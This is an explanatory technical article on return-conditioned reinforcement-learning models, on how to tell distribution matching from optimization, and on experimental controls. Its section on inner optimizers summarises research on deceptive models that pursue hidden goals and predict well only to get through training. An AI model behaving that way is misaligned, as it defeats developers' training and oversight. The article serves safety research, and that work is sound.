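# Behavioral tests that tell distribution matching from optimization in return-conditioned models

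## Return-conditioned models and the two explanations of their success

A return-conditioned model is a machine-learning model that chooses actions based on a description of the current situation and a number specifying how good the final outcome should be. Developers train it on records of good and bad past behavior, each marked with how well it turned out. A user then enters a high number and lets the model act. This often works, and the results can be better than most of those in the records. One explanation is that the model reproduces the actions that accompanied good outcomes in its training data. Another is that it has learned to search for actions that cause good outcomes. Success alone is consistent with both explanations, so telling them apart requires experiments designed for that purpose.

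The method belongs to reinforcement learning, which is machine learning for sequences of decisions. An agent, such as a program that plays a game or steers a robot, acts on an environment. At each step, the agent takes an action based on the environment's current state, which leads to a new state and a reward, a number that can be negative. The agent's policy is the rule that leads from state to action. It can involve chance, such as going left seven times in ten. In tasks that end, one run from start to finish is called an episode, such as one game, drive or conversation. The return is the sum of the rewards collected over an episode. The definition in Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also allows later rewards to count less than earlier ones, but return-conditioned models mostly use the plain sum.

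Reinforcement learning usually aims for a policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible chance outcomes. Many methods use a value function to estimate the return that will follow from a given state, and repeatedly shift the policy toward behavior with higher estimated return. Return-conditioned models have no value function and instead use supervised learning, which trains a model on examples labeled with the right answer.

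Turning reinforcement learning into supervised learning long looked impossible, because a reward shows how useful an action was but not which action would have been best, so there are no correct answers to train on. Barto and Dietterich concluded in 2004 that it could not be done in general. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) quotes their conclusion and gets around the problem by treating each episode as an example of how to get the score it got. An episode that ended with 40 points shows how to score 40, even if it is a poor example of how to play. Luck can also affect the score, which causes separate problems.

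### From records to requests

Training starts from recorded episodes, which may come from human players, an older program, or random button-pressing. The source is called the behavior policy, and its relevant property is how often it took each action in each state. Developers label each step of every episode with its return-to-go, which in a finished record is the sum of the remaining rewards. The model receives a state and a return-to-go and learns to predict the recorded action. Nothing in this training favors a high score, and a bad episode is as useful as a good one because its return-to-go marks it as bad.

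Srivastava and colleagues give a small example. From the starting state, the first action earns 1 point and ends the episode. The other action earns 2 points but leads to a second state, where the only available move loses 1 point and ends the episode. A request to their model specifies both a number of points and a time limit. Based on the recorded episodes, the model should choose the first action when asked for 1 point in one step, and the other action when asked for 1 point in two steps or 2 points in one step. These three cases and the single move from the second state make up the whole model, a table with four rows.

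Records often contain several actions that led to the same result, and the model then learns how often each one was taken. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) describes a video game in which two equally long paths lead around an obstacle, one on each side. If the records contain both paths equally often, the model learns to go left at the fork half the time. Past the fork, only one fast way remains, so the model again assigns a high probability to one action.

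The table is impractical for real tasks. Srivastava and colleagues point out that every request would require a search through the whole data set, and that most combinations of state, return and time limit would have no matching record. So they replace the table with a neural network, which compresses the records and also fills the gaps. In their example, an agent that has hit a ball a few times and noted its speed should be able to work out that a higher speed takes a harder hit, even if no record shows one. The puzzle about these models arises because the network gives answers for situations that never occurred in the data, and its training does not determine how it arrives at them.

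The user sets a target return at the start of an episode. The return-to-go starts at this target, and each reward is subtracted from it until the episode ends. If the target is 100 and the first action earns 30, the model's next input is 70. Negative rewards increase the return-to-go, sometimes beyond what the agent could still earn. Srivastava and colleagues encountered this problem in a simulated moon-landing task and capped the return-to-go.

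The choice of target return is partly a matter of taste. Srivastava and colleagues tested their agents by requesting the average return of the best recent episodes, assuming that what had happened before could probably happen again. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users of later models generally start with a target above the theoretical maximum to push the model toward high-scoring behavior. The risk of a high target is poor coverage, meaning that the training data rarely or never contain the requested return from a given state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats a request far above any return in the data as extrapolation, which the training objective does not constrain.

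### Where the idea came from

Schmidhuber called the method upside-down reinforcement learning because it takes the desired reward as input and outputs an action, whereas the standard approach predicts rewards from actions. Srivastava and colleagues built a version that collects its own training data instead of using a fixed dataset. The agent first trains on random episodes, then generates new ones by requesting returns at or somewhat above the average of its best episodes so far. It adds these to its training data and keeps only the best episodes. Srivastava and colleagues note that the finished agent may no longer follow requests for low returns, because it has seen few of them since early in training.

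Two years later Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea to fixed data sets with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Their model reads a sequence of returns-to-go, states and actions and predicts the next action. In one demonstration they trained it on random walks through a network of points and then requested the highest possible return, which meant the shortest route to a goal. It produced shortest routes without having seen expert examples. It could have done this without planning, because random walks contain some short routes by accident, and a model that has learned which steps tend to go with short remaining distances could combine those steps into a shortest route. The transformer may matter less than the name suggests. The economics survey reports that a small, plain network trained on the same kind of labels matched the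 Decision Transformer on most of a standard set of simulated walking and running tasks.

Language-model developers use a cruder form of return conditioning called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. As Chaudhry describes it in *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), they sample many outputs from a model, keep those that an automatic checker marks correct, and train the model further on them. Users don't specify a target return, because every remaining example has the same label, success. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026), call it a standard method for training language models that act as agents. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one training pass over 6,548 successful programming runs raised a model's success rate on a test of real software repairs from about 11 to about 20 percent. Some of that gain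 probably came from fewer malformed commands, which had been the model's main weakness.

### Copying and planning

Suppose a new employee inherits a notebook in which colleagues have logged a year of drives to the office, with every turn and the total travel time. The employee wants to arrive in 25 minutes and could look up the 25-minute drives and do what those drivers did. If 70 percent of them took the bridge at the first junction and 30 percent took the tunnel, the employee would take the bridge on about seven mornings in ten. The employee could instead use the notebook to work out how the roads connect and how fast traffic moves on each, then compare routes. On most mornings, either method gets the employee to work on time. But if the city closes the bridge, the notebook has no drives recorded under that condition, so an employee who copies past drives is stuck, while one who compares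 routes can find another road.

A model that works like the copying employee is a sampler. It takes each action as often as that action occurred in training episodes with the requested return. Researchers also call this distribution matching, because the distribution of the model's choices matches the one in those episodes.

Planners can have different goals. A return maximizer picks the action with the highest expected return, whatever return the user requests. In the car example, it would take the fastest road even if the user asked for a 40-minute trip. A target hitter picks the action most likely to produce exactly the requested return, so it would try to take 40 minutes. A trained network may not fit any of these descriptions exactly. For example, it could closely copy the records in situations they cover well and use rules of thumb elsewhere.

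### Inner optimizers

Most of this discussion relies on the definition of an optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). An optimizer is a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through settings of the network's parameters. If the trained network is also an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer; a plainer name is inner optimizer. Its objective is whatever happened to produce good results in training, and may differ from the one the developers used to score it.

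The definition is about what happens inside a system. A bottle cap reliably holds water in, but it doesn't search for anything; its designer did the searching. Similarly, a model could act exactly like a return maximizer using only well-tuned, fixed responses. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a lookup table like the four-row one above can never be an inner optimizer, however good its entries are. Behavioral tests can therefore show that plain copying doesn't explain what a model does, but showing that the model searches requires other evidence as well.

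A model can play tic-tac-toe perfectly by following a few simple rules, without searching, but this is not true of chess or Go. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training has a limited amount of tuning to spread over every situation the model might meet, whereas a model that searches can use all its computation on the situation it is in. The more varied the task, the more this favors search. Compactness can also favor search, because a general procedure for solving mazes may take less room than a list of every turn in one long maze. However, training usually has far more computing power available than a single run of the finished model, which favors doing the work in advance. Training also proceeds by small improvements, so it may never build a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place.

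Some researchers thought that training on prediction was especially unlikely to produce a dangerous model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) made this case for large language models. Its main concern is a deceptive model, which has some other goal and predicts well only because that gets it through training. Training is more likely to produce such a model when the intended goal is complicated, as "satisfy human preferences" is, and some unintended goal is much simpler. The paper argues that nearly all the difficulty of predicting text lies in modeling how the world works, which any capable model has to do anyway, so the goal of prediction adds almost no complexity. The training objective also offers no direct incentive to give up accuracy now for a later benefit. And a model can become quite good at prediction before it benefits much from the information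 that it is a model in training.

They called this the easiest version of the problem they knew of, but did not claim it was solved. People make long-range plans, so a model that predicts people well needs some ability to plan, and later training could lead the model to use that ability directly. They also judged fine-tuning on high-reward outputs to be essentially equivalent to reinforcement learning.

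The argument applies fairly well to a return-conditioned model like the Decision Transformer, which learns to predict actions from a fixed set of episodes that includes failures. It applies less well to the 2019 version of upside-down reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data and only the best episodes are kept. The same is true of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Unlike an ordinary text predictor, a return-conditioned model also receives a number as input that could serve as the objective of a search. Whether training ever leads the model to use the number this way is an empirical question.

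Hubinger, one of the people who made this prediction, thinks it has held up well for language models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he wrote that purely predictive training had kept producing predictors rather than agents through a great deal of scaling, and he put the risk from this source at 1 to 5 percent, down from 5 to 10. This assessment covers only the predictive stage of training. Anthropic's *persona selection model* (2026), which describes AI assistants as characters that a predictive model simulates, leaves open whether later training adds goals beyond producing plausible text.

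### Alike in training, different elsewhere

The difference may not show on familiar tasks. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger pointed out that a model with an inner objective and a model built from heuristics can produce the same results throughout training and still generalize very differently. Two models that both search, but for different objectives, can also match in training. Hubinger's example is a model that learns to solve small mazes with a green arrow at the exit. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle, the model may get lost, head for the exit, or make its way skillfully to the arrow, and its results on the small mazes don't show which it will do.

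Anyone relying on a return-conditioned model needs to check different things depending on which explanation is right. If the model is a sampler, its training records are a fair guide to its behavior. If no high-return episode involved some dangerous shortcut, the model is unlikely to take it, and in an unfamiliar situation its likely failure is clumsiness. A return maximizer could find the shortcut without any example of it, so clean records would be much less reassuring. Developers would also need to know what the model is maximizing and how well it does so in situations the records don't cover.

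## Stating what each explanation predicts

An experiment can distinguish copying from planning only if the experimenter states beforehand which actions each explanation predicts. The experimenter can work out how often the sampler, the return maximizer or the target hitter would take each action, given the state and the target return.

### Three rules for choosing an action

The sampler's rule is easiest to derive by counting. Suppose the recorded players reached some state 1,000 times and took action A 800 times and action B 200 times. The return that the user requests followed 80 of the A choices (10 percent) and 120 of the B choices (60 percent). Of the 200 episodes with that return, 120 contain B, so the sampler takes B 60 percent of the time, although the players took it only 20 percent of the time.

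The general version follows from Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of a result given an action into the chance of the action given the result. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive it as the policy that training approaches with unlimited data and a flexible enough network:

**P(action | state, target) = P(action | state) × P(target | state, action) ÷ P(target | state)**

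All the probabilities on the right describe the training data. The first is how often the behavior policy took the action in that state, the second is how often the requested return followed when it did, and the third is how often that return followed from that state, whatever the action. For action B, this gives 0.2 × 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 0.6.

The first factor makes the sampler depend on how often the recorded players took each action. An action they never took has probability zero, however good it is, and an action they took often is more probable than a rarer one that leads to the requested return equally often. If the requested return never followed from the current state, the formula becomes zero divided by zero and gives no prediction.

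A target hitter instead maximizes the probability of getting exactly the requested return. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, formalize this by replacing the task's own rewards with a single reward of 1, which the agent earns if it gets exactly the requested return. The expected reward in this altered task is the probability of hitting the target, so a target hitter is an optimal policy for it. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, make the same distinction between the prediction objective used in training on records and a control objective, which would maximize the chance of the requested outcome.

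A return maximizer optimizes the original rewards, whatever the target. Once it has learned how the environment works, its choices don't depend on how often the recorded players took each action. This is also true of the target hitter, but not of the sampler.

In tasks with several steps, the rules also differ in what they assume about later moves. The sampler judges an action by the outcomes that followed when the recorded players continued from there, even if they played badly. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) calls the resulting problem predictor-policy incoherence. If most of the data come from weak players, an accurate predictive model will treat a move that only a strong player can exploit as evidence of a bad outcome.

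In a made-up board game, the recorded players chose a sharp move and a quiet move equally often. The sharp move wins if the player then finds one precise reply and loses otherwise, and the recorded players found that reply only 5 percent of the time. The quiet move leads to a coin toss that decides the game. When asked for a win, the sampler plays the sharp move with probability 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9 percent. It then always finds the reply, because every recorded win after the sharp move contains it. The sampler wins about 55 percent of its games, about twice the recorded players' 27.5 percent. Either kind of planner would play the sharp move and win every game.

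### A sure payoff against a gamble

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use several one-step tasks to show where the sampler goes wrong. In one, the first action always gives a reward of 0.9, and the second gives 1 with 10 percent probability and otherwise 0. (They leave the size of the risk open; these numbers are one case.) The behavior policy took each action half the time, and the user requests a return of 1.

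The sure payoff never produces a return of exactly 1, so the sampler takes it with probability 0.5 × 0 ÷ 0.05 = 0. It gambles with probability 0.5 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05 = 1 and earns 0.1 on average, while the behavior policy earned 0.5. The target hitter also gambles, because only the gamble can return 1. Only the return maximizer takes the sure payoff. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that, in general, when outcomes involve chance, requesting a high return favors actions with a high upper tail over actions with a high average.

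This task can identify a return maximizer, but it can't distinguish a sampler from a target hitter. Another task from Brandfonbrener and colleagues can distinguish them. In that task, one action gives a return of 1 with 90 percent probability and the other with 10 percent, but the behavior policy took the better action only 10 percent of the time. Successes with the better action (0.1 × 0.9) are therefore as common in the data as successes with the worse one (0.9 × 0.1). When conditioned on a return of 1, the sampler chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5. The maximizer and the target hitter take the better action every time and average 0.9. Changing the target doesn't help the sampler, because the only other return in the data is 0.

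| Task and target | Sampler | Return maximizer | Target hitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 0.9 or a 10% chance of 1, each taken half the time; target 1 | Gamble | Sure payoff | Gamble |
| Same task; target 0.9 | Sure payoff | Sure payoff | Sure payoff |
| 90% or 10% chance of 1, better action taken a tenth of the time; target 1 | Each action half the time | Better action | Better action |

Each policy produces a different pattern across the two tasks. A model that gambles in the first and always takes the better action in the other would fit only the target hitter. As the middle row shows, slightly lowering the target can leave a task unable to distinguish any of the policies.

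### When the predictions coincide

That row is an example of a more general problem. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a sampler performs as well as an optimal planner. Their main theorem makes three assumptions:

- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, the behavior policy achieves the requested return with at least some probability α.
- **Near determinism.** Each action in each state has one normal result, meaning a particular reward and next state. The chance of anything else is at most ε. The starting state can still be random.
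- **Consistency.** The return-to-go falls by exactly the reward received at each step, which is the usual way of running these models.

If an episode has H steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1, the sampler's average return falls short of the average target by at most ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

In a ten-step task where one action in a thousand has an abnormal result, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10 if a tenth of the recorded episodes from each starting state achieved the target. If only a hundredth did, the limit is 10.2 points, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the possible 10. Rare returns are a problem because luck may explain most of them. In a nearly deterministic task, an episode with a common return probably got it through its actions, but one with a very rare return may have got it through an abnormal event that the sampler can't repeat.

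A corollary covers the fully deterministic case, where ε is zero. If the target has some coverage and the user requests the best achievable return from each starting state, the sampler is optimal. Without chance, any recorded sequence of actions that reached the target will reach it again. Multiplying the sampler's probabilities over a whole episode gives zero for every sequence that misses the target. The sampler therefore always hits the target, which here is the highest possible return. The return maximizer gets the same return because it is the highest, and the target hitter gets it because the user asked for it. Another corollary extends the result to nearly deterministic tasks, with a slightly larger allowance for error.

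A high score on such a task is therefore no evidence for any of the three explanations. Many common test tasks are deterministic, including the simulated robot tasks in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' benchmark experiments. The actions may still help distinguish the explanations. If two routes are equally good, the sampler chooses between them in the same proportions as the successful players did, while a planner need not.

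Determinism alone does not guarantee that the two explanations make the same predictions, because coverage can be extremely poor in long tasks. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic example with a good path that pays 1 point per rewarded action and a worse path that pays half a point. The behavior policy rarely keeps to the good path. Each additional point makes a return about ten times rarer on the good path, but only four times rarer on the worse one. The sampler therefore takes the worse path when asked for a modest return. It would take the good path only if asked for a return too high for the worse path to reach, and in a 20-step task, at most one recorded episode in ten billion has such a return. A planner could still work out the better path from records of the individual steps.

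Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* that the usual conditions, coverage and consistency, also limit how well a sampler can do, because together they restrict the user to returns that whole episodes achieved. In their three-step example, the recorded episodes scored 80, 81 and 75, so the sampler can't score above 81, although combining steps from different episodes (stitching) would score higher.

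### The objection that sampling is optimization

So far the sampler has represented copying, and the other two policies have represented optimizing. One could object that the sampler may also be an optimizer. Language models are commonly fine-tuned by maximizing reward with a penalty for straying from the original model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) proves that this procedure has the same solution as updating the original model by Bayes' rule, as if on evidence that its outputs were good. The sampler's formula is also an application of Bayes' rule.

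Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves a precise version of this for tasks that end in either success or failure. A sampler asked for success imitates the actions in successful episodes. Russo shows that this policy exactly solves a trust-region problem, which means finding the largest improvement without moving too far from the current policy. "Improvement" here is an estimate of the gain from changing one action at a time while following the old policy for the rest of the episode.

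Russo's measure of distance is the chi-squared divergence. It takes the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, subtracts 1, squares the result, and averages over actions using the old probabilities as weights. The divergence therefore grows quickly when the new policy favors actions that used to be rare. Raising an action's probability from 1 percent to 20 percent adds 3.61, while dropping an action from 50 percent to zero adds 0.5. The data also determine how far the policy may move, so the user doesn't have to set a limit.

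The proof uses the fact that, among all changes of a given size, the largest estimated gain comes from shifting each action's probability in proportion to how far its success rate is above or below the average. Bayes' rule shifts the probabilities this way, so an action that succeeds 20 percent more often than average becomes 20 percent more likely.

Russo illustrates the result with two slot machines. One pays out with probability 0.495 and the other with 0.505, and the behavior policy plays each half the time, for a success rate of 0.5. Among the successes, 50.5 percent came from the better machine, so the sampler plays it 50.5 percent of the time. The sampler's success rate is therefore 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005. A return maximizer or target hitter would always play the better machine and reach 0.505, so the sampler achieves only 1 percent of the possible improvement over the behavior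 policy.

The example also illustrates what Russo calls the action-influence identity, which says that three quantities are equal in every state:

- **Relative improvement.** The success rate rises by 0.00005 from 0.5, which is 0.0001 of its old value.
- **Policy change.** The two probabilities change by factors of 0.99 and 1.01, for a chi-squared divergence of 0.0001.
- **Action-influence.** This measures how much the choice of action affects success under the behavior policy. It is the standard deviation of the success rates divided by their average, squared: (0.005 ÷ 0.5)², or 0.0001.

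In tasks with more steps, the identity applies to the estimated improvement, and the true improvement in each state is at least as large. An exact sampler therefore succeeds at least as often as its training data, and more often whenever the choice of action affected success. When it improves little, it also hardly changes the policy.

This is consistent with the sure-payoff task, where the sampler earned much less than the behavior policy, because only a return of 1 counts as a success when the requested return is 1. The sampler doubled the success rate from 0.05 to 0.1, even though the average return fell from 0.5 to 0.1. Russo also describes a way to label episodes that preserves the original goal, in which each episode counts as a success with probability equal to its return. With these labels, the sampler would take the sure payoff 90 percent of the time and earn 0.82 on average. Counting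 every return above some threshold as a success has more complicated effects, which depend on the threshold.

Beating the training data is therefore not evidence of inner search, because the sampler's formula alone predicts it. Whether the sampler does better also depends on the baseline. Eysenbach and colleagues consider data from an agent that pursued different goals in different episodes. A sampler trained on the pooled data improves on the pool but may do worse than the agent did when pursuing a particular goal, by about 13 percent in their example.

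### Solving a problem without searching

Russo's theorem shows that the sampler's policy solves an optimization problem, but a model with this policy need not search for the solution. The average of a list of numbers also solves an optimization problem, since it is the value with the smallest total squared distance from those numbers. Anyone can find it by adding and dividing, without comparing candidates. A program could likewise compute the sampler's probabilities from three counts. Russo contrasts success conditioning, where Bayes' rule gives the new policy in a single step, with methods that set up a control problem and solve it by repeated policy search.

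Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an inner optimizer depends on this difference, since it requires a search inside the model. They also note that one can describe almost any system as maximizing something. A brick perfectly maximizes an objective that awards 1 point for doing whatever the brick does. Russo's objective is far more informative, but it also describes the policy from outside.

Repeating the procedure can produce a much better policy without adding a search to the model. In *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, Brun and Sun (2026) study a loop in which each new policy supplies the data for the next. They prove that for a broad class of tasks the loop approaches the best policy that uses only actions from the original data. Progress can be slow. With Russo's two slot machines, their formula implies that the policy needs 230 rounds to reach the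 point where it plays the better machine 99 percent of the time. The final policy is nearly optimal but still consists of two stored probabilities, because the optimization came from repeatedly collecting episodes and favoring the successful ones.

Such loops are less reliable when the model is asked for particular goals or returns. Štrupl and colleagues prove that repeated training of this kind reaches optimal behavior in deterministic environments, but it can fail when chance plays a role. Eysenbach and colleagues show that performance can even get worse with each round.

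Greedy decoding can also make a sampler look like a planner. It always takes the model's most probable action, so a model that gives the better slot machine a probability of 50.5 percent chooses it every time. The model's choices then match those of a return maximizer, although its probabilities are still those of a sampler.

A model could also match the sampler's formula perfectly while doing something like planning internally. To predict actions in an unfamiliar state, it has to estimate how likely the requested return is after each action, and it might do this by simulating what could happen next. If its training data came from people who planned well, it might also have to model their planning. A match would count against the idea that the model chooses its own actions by ranking them, but it would not show how the network computes its predictions.

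## Preparing the models, the data and the comparison policies

The sampler's formula gives exact predictions only if the experimenter can calculate its probabilities. This requires a small task, such as a grid of a few dozen squares with a handful of actions, short episodes and few possible returns. The experimenter can then find every recorded step with a given state and return-to-go, and calculate the fraction of those steps in which each action was taken. These fractions make up the count-based sampler, which serves as the reference for a trained network.

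Action probabilities estimated from counts are noisy. If the true probability of an action is 60 percent, an estimate from 100 matching records will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and one from 10,000 records by about half a point. Matching records are often scarcest at the high returns that are most interesting to request.

It helps to store the probability that the behavior policy gives to every action in every state, not just the action taken. If the experimenter also knows the environment's rules, they can calculate the chance of each return backward from the end of the episode instead of counting. At the last step, these chances follow directly from the rules. One step earlier, the chance of a return of 5 after an action with a reward of 2 is the chance of getting a further 3 from wherever that action leads. Continuing to the first step gives the chance of every return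 after every action, and Bayes' rule turns these chances into the sampler's probabilities. This method also covers possible returns that are missing from the data.

Data from several players complicate both methods. If half the episodes come from a careful player and half from a careless one, an early blunder suggests the careless player, who will probably blunder again. A network that sees several past steps can learn this pattern, so the reference has to use the same past steps. Using a single behavior policy or a network that sees only the current step avoids the problem.

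The actions should be discrete, such as left, right and forward. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Decision Transformer for continuous actions, such as steering angles, can be trained to output the single action that minimizes squared error. That action is an average of the recorded ones. If half the recorded drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average would steer into the obstacle, which neither a sampler nor a sensible planner would do. With discrete actions, the network outputs a probability for each one. The experimenter can read these directly instead of estimating them from thousands of episodes, even in states the network would never reach on its own.

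### How many models to train

The unit of replication is the training run, because two networks trained on the same data may behave differently. A thousand episodes from one network can measure that network precisely, but not the variation between networks. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare trained agents to rats in a maze study, where many runs by one rat would not be enough to describe its subspecies. Ten networks that play 1,000 episodes each provide ten independent observations of what the training method produces, not 10,000.

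The networks should differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. The seed can cause differences that don't show up on familiar data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Every training example fit two rules, one that a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing parentheses, and another that it is valid if they nest properly. All the models reached at least 99 percent accuracy on new strings of the same kind. On strings like "))((", where the rules disagree, some models followed the first rule and others the second. A few classified these strings by the first symbol alone, which they didn't do on familiar strings. The models' behavior on these strings depended most on the number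 of layers and other training settings, but also on the seed.

Some training runs never stabilize on a single rule. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that some language models' accuracy on unfamiliar sentences swung up and down during training, while their accuracy on familiar ones stayed stable. This is a reason to test several saved versions of each network as well as the last one.

A statistically significant result within one training run gives little assurance that other runs will agree. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same training objective gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on one measure of behavior, each significant by its own run's controls. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten runs, identical except for the seed, into two groups of five and found a significant difference between the groups.

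*CRAX* (2026), a set of reinforcement-learning test tasks, gives a rough idea of how many seeds are enough. Its margin of uncertainty shrank from about 90 percent with two seeds to 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. On two tasks, three seeds happened to give similar results, but the next 17 did not match them. The main results use ten seeds.

These warnings about the number of runs come from ordinary reinforcement learning, where each agent collects its own data. Training on fixed data is usually steadier. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained four models per task and generally found little variation in their scores. However, the models in the parentheses experiment also learned from fixed data and had nearly identical scores, so ten runs still seem a sensible minimum for tests that depend on unusual states.

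### Controls with known answers

Before testing a network of unknown type, the experimenter should run the same test on control policies of known type, two that match a distribution and two that optimize.

The two copying controls are the count-based sampler and plain behavior cloning, which trains the same network on the same episodes but leaves out the return. Cloning reproduces the behavior policy, so it shows what a return-conditioned model would do if it ignored the requested return.

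The optimizing policies in the comparison come from value-based learners, which estimate the return that will follow each action and correct each estimate using the estimates for the next step. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested two such learners alongside two forms of cloning and two return-conditioned models. One of the value-based learners, TD3+BC, also has a cloning term in its objective, so it is a poor example of a pure optimizer. For a small task, ordinary Q-learning is a better choice.

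The other optimizing control is an explicit planner. *Exact Fast Batch Simulation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews a standard method. The program tries each action in each state many times and counts how often each next state follows, to estimate the transition probabilities. It then finds the best action at the last step and works backward, each time choosing the action with the highest immediate reward plus expected later reward. With a fixed set of records, the counts come from the actions the recorded players tried.

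This planner maximizes return. To make it aim for a target return instead, the experimenter adds the return-to-go to the state and rewards only episodes that end with a return-to-go of exactly zero. The experimenter needs both versions for tasks like choosing between a sure payoff and a gamble, where the two choose differently.

Suppose that actions A and B in the earlier example each end the episode with a return of either 1 or 0. When the user requests a return of 1, behavior cloning takes B 20 percent of the time, the count-based sampler takes it 60 percent of the time, and both planners always take it. A test in this state can therefore separate the controls. We can't use scores from a deterministic task with good coverage to classify the unknown network, because those scores don't separate the controls.

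The learned controls also show how much error to expect. Neural networks approximate the policy they are trained toward, so a Q-learning network might take B 80 percent of the time instead of always. If it does, an unknown network that takes B 80 percent of the time could be an imperfect optimizer or an imperfect sampler, and the experimenter needs a test where the behavior expected of the two differs more.

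### Temperature

The way the program turns probabilities into actions can change the result. The temperature setting controls how strongly the program favors the most probable actions. The usual method raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the values so that they sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and temperatures near zero amount to greedy decoding.

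A sampler that gives B a probability of 60 percent takes it 69 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and 98 percent of the time at 0.1, where it looks much like a planner. Greedy decoding can also make a gradual change look sudden. If a higher target raises the probability of one of two actions from 45 to 55 percent, a greedy model switches from never taking that action to always taking it.

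At low temperatures, a copying model can even outperform everyone it copied. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained transformers to predict the moves in human chess games. A model trained on players rated up to 1000 and another trained on players rated up to 1300 both played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. The researchers explain this as a majority vote. Different players make different mistakes, so the most common move is often better than any one player's choice. They also prove that at a temperature of 1, a perfect copy of an equal mix of players can't have a higher average reward than the best of them. The majority vote needs some diversity in the training data, and a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

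Experimenters can easily use greedy decoding without noticing. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on the puzzle game 2048, the Decision Transformer from the d3rlpy library always takes its most probable action, though the library can also sample actions at a chosen temperature. Experimenters should report results at a temperature of 1, at one or two lower temperatures and with greedy decoding, and apply the same settings to the count-based sampler. If they have read the action probabilities from the network, they can calculate the results for single decisions without new runs.

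### Updating the return-to-go

The program that runs the model also sets the return requested at each step, usually by subtracting the latest reward from the previous request. Liu and colleagues instead request the highest return that the data contain from the current state.

One test of the new rule used a simulated maze. Some recorded episodes started on the left and went straight to the goal, while others started at the bottom and moved upward without reaching it. To reach the goal from the bottom, a model has to begin like the second group and finish like the first. The model succeeded with the new rule, provided the program's estimate of the highest return was close enough. When a tenth of the episodes reached the goal, an estimate aimed at the top 5 percent of returns worked, but one aimed at the top 15 percent failed.

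The action-predicting network gets the same training under both rules. Someone who saw only the route might conclude that the network had planned it, although the lookahead came from the separate estimate of the best return. The shortest-path demonstration in *Decision Transformer* has a similar weakness, because it conditioned on the largest possible return at each point of the path. Tests of the network itself should use the plain subtraction rule.

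Many return-conditioned models receive a series of past returns-to-go. Wang and colleagues proved in 2026 that, under standard assumptions, only the latest one should affect the predicted action. For example, the series 100, 70, 60 contains the same information as the latest value, 60, plus the two rewards already received, 30 and 10. Those rewards add no useful information beyond the past states and actions, so the older values are redundant. This doesn't hold in tasks where rewards carry information about a hidden part of the state.

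Real networks may still use the older returns-to-go. In the robot tasks that Wang and colleagues examined, the Decision Transformer spread its attention, the weight it gives each input, widely over past steps. Blocking the older returns-to-go changed its scores by at most 1.5 points across nine data sets. But those scores came from ordinary episodes, in which the returns-to-go always matched the rewards.

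Editing the target partway through an episode can break that match. Changing 100, 70, 60 to 100, 70, 20 implies that the last reward was 50, when it was really 10. Lowering every value by 40 instead gives 60, 30, 20, which preserves both rewards. In theory the two edits have the same effect, because the latest value is 20 in both. If the network responds differently to them, it is using the older values, and its response to the first edit may be caused by the impossible history rather than the lower target. Experimenters can try both edits, or use a network that sees only one step.

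### Bloom's gridworld models

Joseph Bloom, in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, trained small Decision Transformers to study their internals. The first task was a grid with obstacles that move at random. The agent earns up to 1 point for reaching a green square, with less for slower arrivals. If it hits a wall or obstacle, it loses 1 point and the episode ends. Bloom tried networks with up to two layers and chose one with a single layer, a width of 128 and two attention heads, the units that move information between inputs. Its only inputs were the current state and return-to-go.

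For training data, Bloom stored the episodes that a reinforcement-learning agent produced while it was learning, so they ranged from clumsy to skilled. This was quick, but it meant the behavior policy kept changing.

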